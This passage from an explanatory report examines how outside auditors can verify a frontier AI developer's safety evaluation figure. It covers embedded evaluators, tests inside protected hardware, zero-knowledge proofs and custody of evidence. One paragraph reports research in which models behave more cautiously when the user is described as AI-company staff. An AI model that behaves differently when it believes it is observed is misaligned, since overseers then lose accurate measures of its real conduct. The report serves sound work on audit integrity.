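Money can create the same dependence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

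Working from inside could also distort a rerun. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which models behaved differently depending on how the user was described to them. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user was described as an employee of an AI company. If an embedded evaluator reran the 1,000 requests from an account that identified the user as staff, the model might comply less often than it does with customers. The auditor should therefore record any information the model received about the user.

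California may extend the practice. Mondaq reports that the state's Government Operations Agency had until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor on placing state-credentialed verification organisations inside frontier developers. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, so an evaluator who helped a developer design a test should not audit the result.

### Tests inside protected hardware

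A developer and an auditor can also use the trusted execution environments described earlier to run a test without showing each other their secrets. The auditor encrypts the requests and the grader, and the developer encrypts the weights, so that only the protected area of the machine can open them. Both check a signed digest of the program before releasing their keys. The program then runs the test and returns only the output they agreed on.

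Tests of this method have been small, and the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was expensive to run. Nvidia's H100 GPUs have a protected mode that should make the method much cheaper. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried its software on these GPUs with Anthropic and UK AISI. These trials used only small systems that were not in production.

The hardware's signature is also least reliable when the developer being checked owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD protected environments with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has in its own data centre. Running the test in a data centre that neither party controls would reduce the risk.

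If the program outputs only the final percentage, nobody can rescore the replies to find a grader's mistakes. It should also output the encrypted transcripts and their digests, so that a later reviewer can open the transcripts under agreed conditions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and another to the requests. Like a digest, a commitment fixes a file's contents without revealing them. The developer then calculates a short proof that the committed weights, applied to the committed requests, give replies that score 30 out of 960 under a stated grading program. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the requests. South and colleagues proposed evaluations of this kind in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024).

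Such proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. One pass can cover a whole stored reply, so 960 replies would take up to ten days on the same equipment. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the same number of replies from a trillion-parameter model could take over two years, though many machines could share the work. If the grader is also a language model, the developer must also prove its calculations.

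These systems work with whole numbers, so the proof covers a rounded version of the model. The rounding may make some of its replies differ from those that customers receive.

| Question about the 3.1% | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did these weights produce the replies? | Yes, if nobody has broken the hardware | Yes, for the rounded model |
| Does the score follow from the replies? | Yes, if the grader ran inside | Yes, if the proof covers the grader |
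| Were the requests suitable? | No | No |
| Did the grader judge the replies correctly? | No | No |
| Was this the only run? | No | No |
| Do customers use these weights? | Only with a separate check | Only with a separate check |

For now, a trusted person who reads the 960 replies will learn more about the figure than either method could show, at far lower cost. The technical methods will be more useful when there is no one both sides trust enough, for instance in a test between rival governments.

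### Who should hold copies

Developers have good reasons to restrict copies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Every copy of a working poison recipe is also one more that could be stolen, and most audit organisations are much smaller than the developers they audit. Tlaie and Farrell describe an intermediate form of access in which outsiders can run any process on a model but can't take a copy of its weights.

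Auditors need their own copies of the evidence because the developer may later benefit if it is unavailable. If the 3.1% turns out to be wrong, the developer could blame the auditor, who would have to defend the work with files the developer controls. Redaction raises a similar problem because, according to one of Reuters' sources, what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which would at least warn readers.

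Auditors can also protect what they hold. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists security tests at least once a year, regular reviews of who has access, and escalation of alerts that staff leave unresolved for 12 hours. These measures seem adequate for score files and ordinary transcripts, but it would be unwise to rely on them for a frontier model's weights, which a hostile government might try to steal.

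The two sides' strongest arguments concern different files, so a single rule would be a mistake. For the 3.1% figure, the auditor should keep full copies of the manifest, score file, error codes, grading instructions and their own labels. The 930 replies marked as refusals can usually also go into the auditor's file, once someone has checked them for the compliant replies the grader missed. The weights can stay with the developer.

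The 30 compliant replies are the hardest records to find a place for, because they are the most dangerous and the most likely to be disputed. The auditor could keep an encrypted copy while an independent custodian holds the key, with written rules for when to release it. The auditor would then have the documents that California arguably requires, and the developer would know that nobody could read the copy without the custodian's agreement. Illinois law would still allow the developer to refuse this arrangement, so the auditor should settle it with the developer before accepting the engagement.
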